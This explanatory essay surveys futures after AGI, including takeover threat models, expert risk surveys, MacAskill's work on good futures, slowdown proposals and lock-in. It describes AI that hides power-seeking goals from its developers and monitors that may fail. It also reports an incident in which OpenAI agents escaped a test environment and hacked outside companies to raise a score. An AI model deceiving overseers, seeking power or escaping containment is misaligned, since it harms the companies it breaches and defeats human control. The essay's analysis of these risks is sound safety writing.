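The group also needs AI that reliably follows its instructions. If nobody knows how to build that, conspirators who hand their army to machines may end up putting the machines in power instead of themselves. Quarrels within the group, stronger foreign rivals and the choice of a successor could also threaten their rule, although very long lives could postpone that choice indefinitely.

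### AI takeover or extinction

In the last of the six futures, AI takes power without any human plotting it. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they can observe, so a system that shares their goals and one that only pretends to could behave identically until the second has a chance to act freely. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek power and to hide that it was doing so.

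In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

AI takeover and human extinction are different outcomes. An AI that took control might kill everyone, ignore people until it needed their land and energy, or keep them comfortable but give them no say. People could also cause extinction themselves, for instance with a disease that AI helped them design.

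There are several reasons to doubt that AI will take over. Training may give AI roughly the goals its developers intend. A deceptive system would have to fool every test, because people could stop it after catching it once if they responded properly. Companies also run many different AI systems, some of which could monitor the others. None of these protections is certain to work. Systems from the same company may share a flaw, and a company in a race might respond to a warning with a superficial fix and carry on.

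An AI takeover might not require the magical technology that some sceptics say such stories rely on. Genewein and colleagues do warn that even superintelligent AI wouldn't be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or reshape matter with tiny robots. But their report also lists nearly a thousand flaws that AI found in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Each flaw could let an intruder gain extra control over a machine. OpenAI had the AI draft repairs, but a hostile system could have exploited the flaws instead. If people had already put AI in charge of armies, factories and power grids, it would need even less to take over.

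So the third test doesn't exclude a takeover. Neither does the second, since an AI strong enough to overcome humanity would have few competitors except other AI. Most of the disagreement is about the first test, because it is unclear whether ordinary training and deployment would lead to a system that seeks power and can take it.

### Are the middle futures too ordinary?

Some writers would rule out most of these futures because they think only two outcomes are plausible. Either AI progress stops, because it hits a limit or people stop it, or superintelligent AI changes the world beyond recognition. They argue that AGI would replace the judgement of lawmakers and campaigners as well as the labour of workers, so it makes no sense to imagine it alongside today's laws, political parties and company shares.

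This is a strong objection to any account in which AGI arrives and changes only who has a job. It applies particularly to the future with shared income, which needs courts to protect a fund and elections that still matter. It is a weaker objection to tool AI, which is a version of stopping. It is also compatible with AI spreading slowly for a decade or two, because people who expect a strange world in 2060 can still expect a fairly familiar one in 2035.

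A world full of digital minds and self-replicating machines could have anything from one ruler to thousands of independent communities, or no human influence at all. Old institutions can also survive radical change. England had a monarch and a parliament in 1520 and has both today, though who elects the parliament and what it does have changed almost completely. But people had five centuries to adapt those institutions gradually, and AI might compress a similar amount of change into a few years.

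Genewein and colleagues describe how AI could speed up AI research, which would speed up AI further. In theory this growth could accelerate without limit, but in natural systems such growth usually runs into obstacles and levels off. Nobody knows how far AI would get before that happened.

### What would make a future good?

The six futures mainly differ in who holds power. People who write about good futures after AGI tend to ask something else, which is what would make the result worth having. Their answers fall into about five groups:

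- Abundance could make cooperation pay. When everyone is getting richer quickly, fighting over a slightly bigger share isn't worth the risk.
- Many ways of life could exist side by side, as long as anyone can leave a community they dislike.
- Humanity could avoid permanent decisions for now and aim for a safe position from which it can think longer.
- People could strike a bargain with more powerful AI, keeping a small part of the universe and letting AI have the rest.
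- AI could work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and then help to bring it about.

These ideas can overlap. For example, abundance could support a world of many communities, and a long period of reflection could end in either of the last two. They also fit several of the six futures. Shared income and d/acc both leave room for different ways of life, and tool AI is a natural way to gain time for reflection.

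Most of the other futures have more trouble with the tests. A right to leave one's community needs an enforcer stronger than any community, and nobody could leave the enforcer's control. A bargain with an AI works only if the AI has a reason to keep its word. If people could understand its thinking well enough to trust its promise, they could probably have built a trustworthy AI in the first place. Delaying permanent decisions is difficult because staying safe may require making some, such as deciding who may build the most powerful systems.

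Above all, most of these visions describe a stable result but give little detail about the years before it, when AI is advancing quickly, the new institutions don't exist yet and several parties could still seize control. A plan for abundance has to include a reason why nobody would make a last attempt to seize power just before abundance arrived.

### How one future can lead to another

The six futures can also follow one another as stages. AI World lists different scenarios, including a sudden take-off, dominance by a few companies, international diplomacy and an arms race between the United States and China. Several of these are routes to a future. An arms race, for instance, could end in rule by one state, an AI takeover or an agreement to stop once both sides are exhausted.

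| Future | Hardest test | What it could turn into |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation with shared income | Keeping up with rivals that share nothing | Rule by a small group, or a slow loss of control to AI |
| Tool AI | Rivals who don't trust each other to hold back | Any of the others, once somebody builds AGI |
| Defence-first development | Attackers with stronger AI | Centralised rule after a catastrophe, or shared income |
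| Normal technology | None in the short run; it may not last | Any of the others |
| Rule by a small group | Other states, and AI that reliably obeys | AI takeover, or a freer society if the rulers fall out |
| AI takeover | Whether ordinary training leads to it | Probably nothing that people choose |

Normal technology could lead to any of the other futures, because it keeps today's institutions in place while the machines improve. It would give people time to set up share funds, treaties and defences, but not a sense of urgency. Tool AI would give them the same time by deliberate choice, but would need a far stronger agreement.

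Tool AI and d/acc might also work together, a possibility Erkers discusses in Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). The two conflict over the release of powerful models. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on it because users can remove the safeguards, but decentralisation is easier when anyone can have a copy. A combination would probably spread narrow tools widely, for tasks such as vaccine design or software repair, and keep the most dangerous general systems under shared control.

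The order matters most for plans that begin by concentrating power, such as having a trustworthy government or company win the race and share power afterwards. The researcher in *All Watched Over* doubts that this would work, and compares it with bloody revolutions that end in authoritarian regimes. Some winners have given up power voluntarily, as George Washington did, but he led soldiers who could go home. A ruler with an obedient machine army would face much less pressure to leave.

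### What experts expect

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues and analysed 1,580 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. It asked them how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

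A quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more, as Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

In the 2023 round of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that 59 per cent of researchers who were pessimistic overall still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. When asked in the 2024 round what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent of researchers chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace.

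The wording of AI Impacts' questions made a large difference to researchers' forecasts. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2042. Asked when AI could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, they gave a date 56 years later, 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this kind of sensitivity to wording among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

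The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked a narrower question, about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It also asked separately about slow AI progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
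|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

For comparison, the median expert gave a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100, if AI progressed rapidly. Unlike the AI Impacts survey, this one would exclude a bloodless coup by AI and include a war that killed a billion people but left the survivors in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities like these are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past extinctions from AI to base them on. They are right that the numbers aren't measurements, but the answers are still evidence that informed people see more than one possible future.

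### How far the forecasts missed

Earlier forecasts of AI's abilities have been poor, and most were too low. Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen.

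Todd made some of the errors too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 94 per cent in September 2026. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a person three hours. It reached that level in April.

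The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's own panel had been closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30 per cent or less.

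Forecasters did much better on the economy, where most expected no large effects on output or jobs by now. *AI 2027*, one of the more aggressive scenarios, has also held up well. According to Todd, events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed it described, and the largest AI company's revenue is ahead of the scenario's projection.

None of this shows that forecasts of disaster are too low, since someone who badly misjudged how soon AI will prove theorems can still be right about whether it will kill people. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts think that faster progress raises the danger, because it leaves society less time to adapt. If the institute's slow and rapid cases were the only two possibilities, someone who gave the rapid case a 20 per cent chance would put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 3.6 per cent. If the past two years raised that chance to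 60 per cent, the risk would be 6.8 per cent, nearly twice as high, even if they still thought each case was as dangerous as before.

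## What would push the future toward better or worse outcomes?

Forecasts of catastrophe don't measure how good the future would be without one. Many people assume that a civilisation that survives and grows rich will end up good, since wealth removes many causes of misery and better-informed people make better choices. This is an optimistic form of determinism, though its supporters can accept that extinction or an AI takeover is possible.

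The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues against this in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with the researcher Fin Moorhouse. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, will achieve on average 10 per cent of the value it could have. The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best possible. Removing every threat to survival would raise that to 10 per cent, while making sure that survivors did as well as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views, but he thinks it is much less clear how to improve the long-run future than how to prevent a disaster.

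### Is a very good future a small target?

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a mostly great future as one with at least half that value. They count a future as half as valuable as the best one if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best one and extinction.

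Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace on a restored Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and animals suffer very little. Most of us would be delighted with that, but they think it could still fall far short of the best possible future, because one mistake might lose most of the value and the inhabitants might never notice.

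The treatment of digital minds is a clear example of a choice that could make the future better or worse. If people own digital minds as they own software today, the largest population in history could live much worse than it needed to. If digital minds get full voting rights instead, they could soon outnumber humans and control how society is run, which would be a disaster if human values matter in a special way. The outcome also depends on what makes a life go well. Today it hardly matters whether the answer is pleasure or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, because health and money help with both. But a civilisation that could design minds might fill the universe with beings in constant bliss who know nothing and love nobody. That would be wonderful if pleasure is all that matters for wellbeing, but nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge are essential to it.

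People have made mistakes of this size before. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery, the subjugation of women or very cruel punishment, and it often wasn't obvious to them that these were wrong.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a simple model in which a future's value is the product of five independent factors, such as how it treats digital minds and how it divides up resources. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures are worth at least half that much.

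The model's result depends heavily on the five factors being independent. If they all rose and fell together, perhaps because the same wise or foolish institutions decided everything, the average future would be worth 1/6, more than five times its value under independence, even though each factor would still average 0.5. The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, because a civilisation could spread suffering across the universe, and making humanity more powerful might then do harm.

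The researcher Carl Shulman points out a different problem. If value depends on very many factors, any improvement still leaves most of them wrong and the result close to zero. Fixing two factors out of five would raise the average from 0.03 to 0.125, which is worth doing, but fixing two out of a hundred would achieve next to nothing. So the more factors the future's value depends on, the less reason there is to work on individual ones.

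### The trouble with the yardstick

The most serious objection is to the way Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value. On the moral views that make the target smallest, value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Anyone who holds such a view should give up a guaranteed paradise across our galaxy for a 1 in 10 billion chance of an ideal society filling the reachable universe, even if the alternative is extinction. Hardly anybody would accept that gamble, and a sensible person might conclude that this measure of value is wrong.

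Moorhouse and MacAskill take this seriously, and say themselves that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. The natural escape is to put an upper limit on how good a future can be, so that a common-sense utopia already gets most of the way there. They reply that most versions of this idea turn out to be demanding too:

- If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain many other civilisations, then anything humanity does is a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, value still rises almost in proportion to resources.
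- If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, and good and bad things count separately, one star system's worth of misery among all the stars could be enough to stop the future from being mostly great.
- If good and bad things are added together before the limit applies, the target is large. But then a million galaxies of misery, balanced by a million galaxies of happiness and one extra happy star system, would count as mostly great.

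These replies make a good case that nobody has a tidy theory on which a great future is easy to reach, but a weaker case that the common-sense judgement is false. The argument covers only moral views that can rank every pair of gambles consistently, and many people's values can't. Even among views that can, the answer depends on how you combine them. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on an unlimited view and 0.8 on each of two limited ones. Averaging the three with equal weight gives about 0.53, which barely counts as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that other ways of combining the views let the unlimited one dominate, and they don't claim to know which way is right.

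Moorhouse has since added that a low score can mislead, because a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could still contain far more joy and freedom than the world has ever had.

### Would people agree on what is good?

A small target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers build aircraft every day. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, therefore asks whether future people would aim well. To do so, most people with power would have to agree on what to aim for, be right about it, and care enough to act on it.

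One reason for hope is that people already agree on a lot, such as the value of health, wealth and freedom. But these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them is weak evidence of what people would want once they had plenty. Small differences in values could matter much more then, just as two people walking in slightly different directions from the same spot are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

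Moral progress is another reason for hope, but Moorhouse and MacAskill offer explanations for it that wouldn't guarantee further progress after AGI. Liberal values may have spread because particular countries won particular wars, because they suit industrial economies, or because trading partners find it convenient to think alike. Past reforms also relied on victims who could protest and strike, but chickens can't do either, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

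Superintelligent advisers would correct many of the factual mistakes that cause a good deal of moral disagreement. But people might choose advisers who help with the goals they already have, as politicians do. Great wealth might make people more generous, since there is a limit to how much of it anyone can enjoy, but so far it has had little effect. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn them $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion.

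The paper's main argument applies whether or not there is an objective moral truth. If there is one, it may seem so alien to most people that they might learn it and ignore it. If there isn't, people who start from different intuitions have no reason to end up with exactly the same values. This second half is convincing only if a narrow range of futures counts as good, because rough agreement would be enough to reach a wide one. Anyone who rejected the paper's standard for judging futures can therefore be more hopeful here too.

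### Trade, threats and concentrated power

People may not need to agree if they can bargain. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as many happy minds as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this kind of trade the most likely route to a mostly great future.

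Trade works best when people want different things. If two groups each want every galaxy used to worship their own god, neither can give way without losing much of what it wants. An environmentalist would be a much better trading partner for either of them.

Bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over his resources. If suffering counts a hundred times as heavily as happiness, threats carried out with just 1 per cent of all resources would cancel out the good done with the other 99. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied threats closely and that writing about them may encourage them.

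Trade also can't promote values that nobody in power holds. If one person in a thousand has the best values, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that any of ten randomly chosen rulers would have them, but among ten thousand it is almost certain that several would. Real rulers aren't chosen at random, and people who seize power are probably worse than average. Some early readers of the essay thought that even a global dictator with good advice would work out what was valuable and do it, but this would happen only if the dictator wanted to know.

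Moorhouse and MacAskill end up slightly more hopeful than they began. MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now estimates 5 to 10 per cent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the best future to a small island that a ship will probably miss. One participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* agrees that the island is small but questions why anyone should aim for it. The participant suggests it might be better to improve the ship so that it reliably moves into better waters. MacAskill recommends something close to this in practice. He wants humanity to reach a state he calls viatopia, in which catastrophe is very unlikely, many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible and people make the major decisions carefully.

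People who disagree about the perfect future can still agree on much of what would make the future better or worse, and can use that to judge what is happening now. Seven factors matter most.

| Factor | Direction in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading developers | A few, close together, so they race but nobody dominates |
| Speed of progress | Rising, with a few short voluntary delays |
| Ownership of AI companies | Slightly wider, still very unequal |
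| Workers' bargaining power | Strong for AI researchers, but probably temporary |
| Outside inspection | Better than a year ago, but voluntary |
| United States and China | Talking, with no binding limits |
| Protective technologies | Ahead in some areas, behind in others |

### Leading developers and the gap between them

A developer far ahead of its rivals can slow down without losing its lead, but it might also be able to dominate everyone else. When several developers are close together, none of them can dominate the others, but each falls behind by being careful.

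The second description fits better today. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to *‘Beyond our control’* in The Business Times. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he also thinks their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The blogger Alberto wrote in September, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled away from everyone else, but Google has since released four frontier models in about a month.

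### How fast AI improves

Faster progress leaves less time to deal with each new danger, though delay costs lives too.

Two events in July 2026 made the speed of AI development a political issue. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August.

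The AI workers who signed the open letter wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but they didn't ask for an immediate one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown now. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. On 30 November he proposed a law with five parts, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists:

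1. Developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a stronger one.
5. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

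The fourth measure addresses the possibility that AI could speed up its own development. Suppose a developer takes eight months to build its next model, and each model halves the time needed to build the one after. The developer could then build any number of models in less than 16 months. With a three-month wait before each one, five models would take 30.5 months instead of 15.5, and models would always be at least three months apart. The wait would have little effect if progress were slow, but a large one if progress became very fast. Shortages of chips or ideas might slow the process even without a wait.

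Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of its own. It waits 14 days, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that this means much, because nobody outside the company saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. The company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share filing. Because lying to investors is illegal, the filing makes the delay more likely to be real, but it doesn't show that the delay is long enough to matter.

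Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he believes companies can build it safely.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that big companies can absorb the fixed cost of compliance and small ones can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). If the rules cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would go bankrupt.

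That is a good argument against applying the rules to everyone. Lawmakers could avoid most of the problem by covering only the most powerful models, and Amodei presents his plan as legislation for the frontier. A company trying to break into the frontier would still face the cost, so the leaders would get some protection from newcomers. But if the waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, the leader has to wait while the followers catch up, so a company that wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to choose that rule.

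Regulatory capture can also happen later, when officials write the detailed rules and hire experts from the companies they regulate. The motives behind a proposal matter less than who would enforce it and whether smaller developers and the public could challenge the enforcers' decisions.

### Who owns the companies

Wider ownership of AI companies would spread the gains from automation. Ownership widened slightly on 19 November, when Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest stock-market debut in history. MSCI soon added the company to its global share indexes, which forces index funds to buy the stock, so many people with ordinary pensions now own a little of Anthropic.

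The poorer half of American households would gain very little if a company's shares rose by $1 trillion and households owned them in the same proportions as other public shares. On Trammell and Patel's figures, and assuming roughly 130 million households, the richest 1 per cent would gain $540 billion, or over $400,000 per household, and the poorer half would gain $10 billion, or about $150 per household.

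Small shareholders also have little say in what a company does, and investors usually want growth. Anthropic warned in its filing that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Its share price rose when it publicised the six-week delay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds were buying that day anyway, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors value caution.

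### Bargaining power while people are still needed

AI companies listen to researchers they can't easily replace. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says he asks recruits who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose it. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Amodei has a stake in this account, but the mechanism is plausible because top researchers are scarce.

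They still have that influence, and some want to use it. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. The July statement is weaker evidence of workers' power than it looks, because Amodei and other senior executives signed it too, so nobody had to make a concession.

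As AI agents take over more of the research, researchers' threats to resign will count for less. Other workers will face the same problem later, but they can also vote. The Business Times reports that sweeping Democratic victories in November's midterm elections, along with public worry about AI, have made safety laws more likely. Congress hadn't passed one by the start of December.

### Outside inspection

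Inspection makes companies' promises to slow down believable, and a government can't enforce a waiting period without knowing when training ended. Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators work permanently inside every frontier company to check whether it follows the practices it describes. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let them in.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises the commitment but finds that evaluators aren't getting everything an employee would, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also thinks a company could easily satisfy a law on risk reports without being careful. Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with a California law and has another that it treats as its real policy. He still values the reports because they often contain embarrassing facts that outsiders wouldn't otherwise know.

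Outsiders can see more than they could a year ago, but mainly at companies that volunteer for inspection, and a developer with something to hide would be the least likely to volunteer.

### The United States and China

If the United States and China race to develop AI, each has a reason to excuse risks at home. An agreement between them would remove that reason. It would also address the most common American objection to any slowdown, which is that China wouldn't join.

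Both governments rejected Amodei's September appeal. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. Xi's suspicion had some basis, because Amodei also wanted tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. He now supports three bills that would impose such limits, which lawmakers hope to include in a defence law before the end of the year. Export controls could give American companies a longer lead and therefore more time to be careful, but they also give China reason to believe that a slowdown is meant to keep it behind.

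The two governments are still talking. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's runaway software for a deliberate attack. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China's account was that both countries should keep AI under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

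These talks are an improvement on September's insults. But neither country has accepted a limit it would find burdensome, and the promises are too vague to check.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed his call. Governments could easily sign such a pact, but it would be hard to apply because a government can say it controls a system it no longer understands.

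### Which technologies arrive first

The same AI can find a weakness and help repair it, so much depends on who has the AI first. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and cryptographers quickly formed a group to review it. Defenders learned of the weakness before anyone could exploit it, which is roughly how differential technological development should work.

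In the July escape, by contrast, OpenAI's agents could break into other companies before OpenAI could reliably contain them. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, stronger agents with bad goals might spread across hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Anthropic's 14-day rule is a small attempt to put safety work first. For two weeks, a new frontier model can be used for safety and security research but not to make its successors more capable. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work counts as safety. The boundary between safety and capability work is blurred, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful as a product.

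Sacks's concern for small developers is a reason to exempt small models from the rules, but the exemption would leave out many models that anyone can download and modify. As those models improve, a waiting period for frontier models would only give defenders a head start.

### Central control cuts both ways

Many of these measures depend on someone having the power to stop others. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls this the weak point of Amodei's plan. He complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could switch it off. A government that can block a dangerous model can also block a critic's model, or demand favours from a company that needs its approval.

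Suppose each of ten developers has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing an irreversible accident, so the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent. If the government merged them into one project with the same 1 per cent risk, and there were a 5 per cent chance that whoever controlled the project would use it to seize power, the total risk would fall to about 6 per cent. If the chance of a seizure were 10 per cent, the total would rise to about 11 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they would vary by country. People who mainly fear accidents therefore tend to favour central control, while those who mainly fear tyranny tend to oppose it, even when they agree about everything else.

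A regulator that can stop a model but can't own or run one is safer than a national AI project, because anyone who seized it would gain much less power. Amodei's plan would also leave American states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and courts would keep holding companies responsible for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the federal rules. A president who captured the regulator would still have to deal with state governments and judges.

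## When would the future stop being open?

A slow regulator, a weak treaty or a bad president does limited harm if people can correct the mistake later. The stakes are much higher if some mistakes become permanent.

Social scientists usually call a choice locked in when it has become hard to reverse, and *Why do we need social singularity?* uses the term this way. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) instead say that a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a particular time if its final outcome is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial chance afterwards.

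*AGI and Lock-in*, the full paper (Forethought, 2023), explains this choice. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. To apply that definition, you have to say who is able to change what, and often you can't. For example, a dictator who will live forever might be able to end censorship at any time but never want to. Change would be possible, but nobody should expect it.

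Defining lock-in by uncertainty also means that it can happen while the world keeps changing. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, that country's laws and leaders might change many times over the next thousand years, but the outcome of the rivalry could still have ruled out most of the futures that were likely before.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by the uncertainty of an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one and still can't predict chance events such as the weather. If the definition used our own uncertainty, a good forecast would be enough to lock in the future. They admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought carefully and remains willing to change its mind.

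### Two urns

Put one red ball and one blue ball in an urn. Draw a ball without looking, return it with another ball of the same colour, and repeat forever. The share of red balls jumps around at first and then settles down. Before the first draw, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the variance of the final share is 1/12. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, a standard measure of how spread out the possibilities are.)

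Suppose the first ball is red. The urn now holds two red balls and one blue, so the expected final share of red rises from a half to two thirds, and its variance falls from 1/12 to 1/18. A blue first ball would reduce the variance by the same amount, so the first draw removes a third of the uncertainty about the final share. On average, two draws remove half of it, ten draws five sixths, and a hundred draws about 98 per cent.

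The share of red never becomes fixed, because every draw changes it a little and a blue ball is always possible. But the range of likely final shares keeps narrowing, mostly in the early draws. Even after a red first ball, red still has a 25 per cent chance of ending up in the minority.

This pattern depends on the rule for adding balls. If you add a ball of the opposite colour after each draw, the urn corrects itself, and the share of red settles at one half whatever the first draws were. People who think AI leads to one outcome believe history works like this self-correcting urn, while those who worry about lock-in think it works like the self-reinforcing one, at least from now on.

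### Why past regimes didn't last

Until now, rulers who tried to lock in the future have mostly failed. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, Egyptians gradually returned to the old religion and demolished many of the monuments.

Even a regime that survives its founder changes with each successor. North Korea has tried to keep its ideology intact, but Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, notes that each new leader has differed in personality, health and competence.

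Outsiders have ended other regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the war. Foreigners can also unsettle a government without invading. Japan had almost eliminated guns while it was isolated, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

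New technology has broken up stable arrangements too. Castles once made lords very hard to dislodge, until attackers found better weapons.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that AGI could remove all these causes of change. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot, to illustrate that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee change in the future. Whether history is now settling into one outcome depends on what AGI makes possible.

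### Constitutions that enforce themselves

Suppose a government wants its constitution to last forever. MacAskill describes how it could use AGI to do this:

1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives that AGI control of the government, or designs every military and police robot to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
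4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check that the working copies still have their original goals.

He compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's machines.

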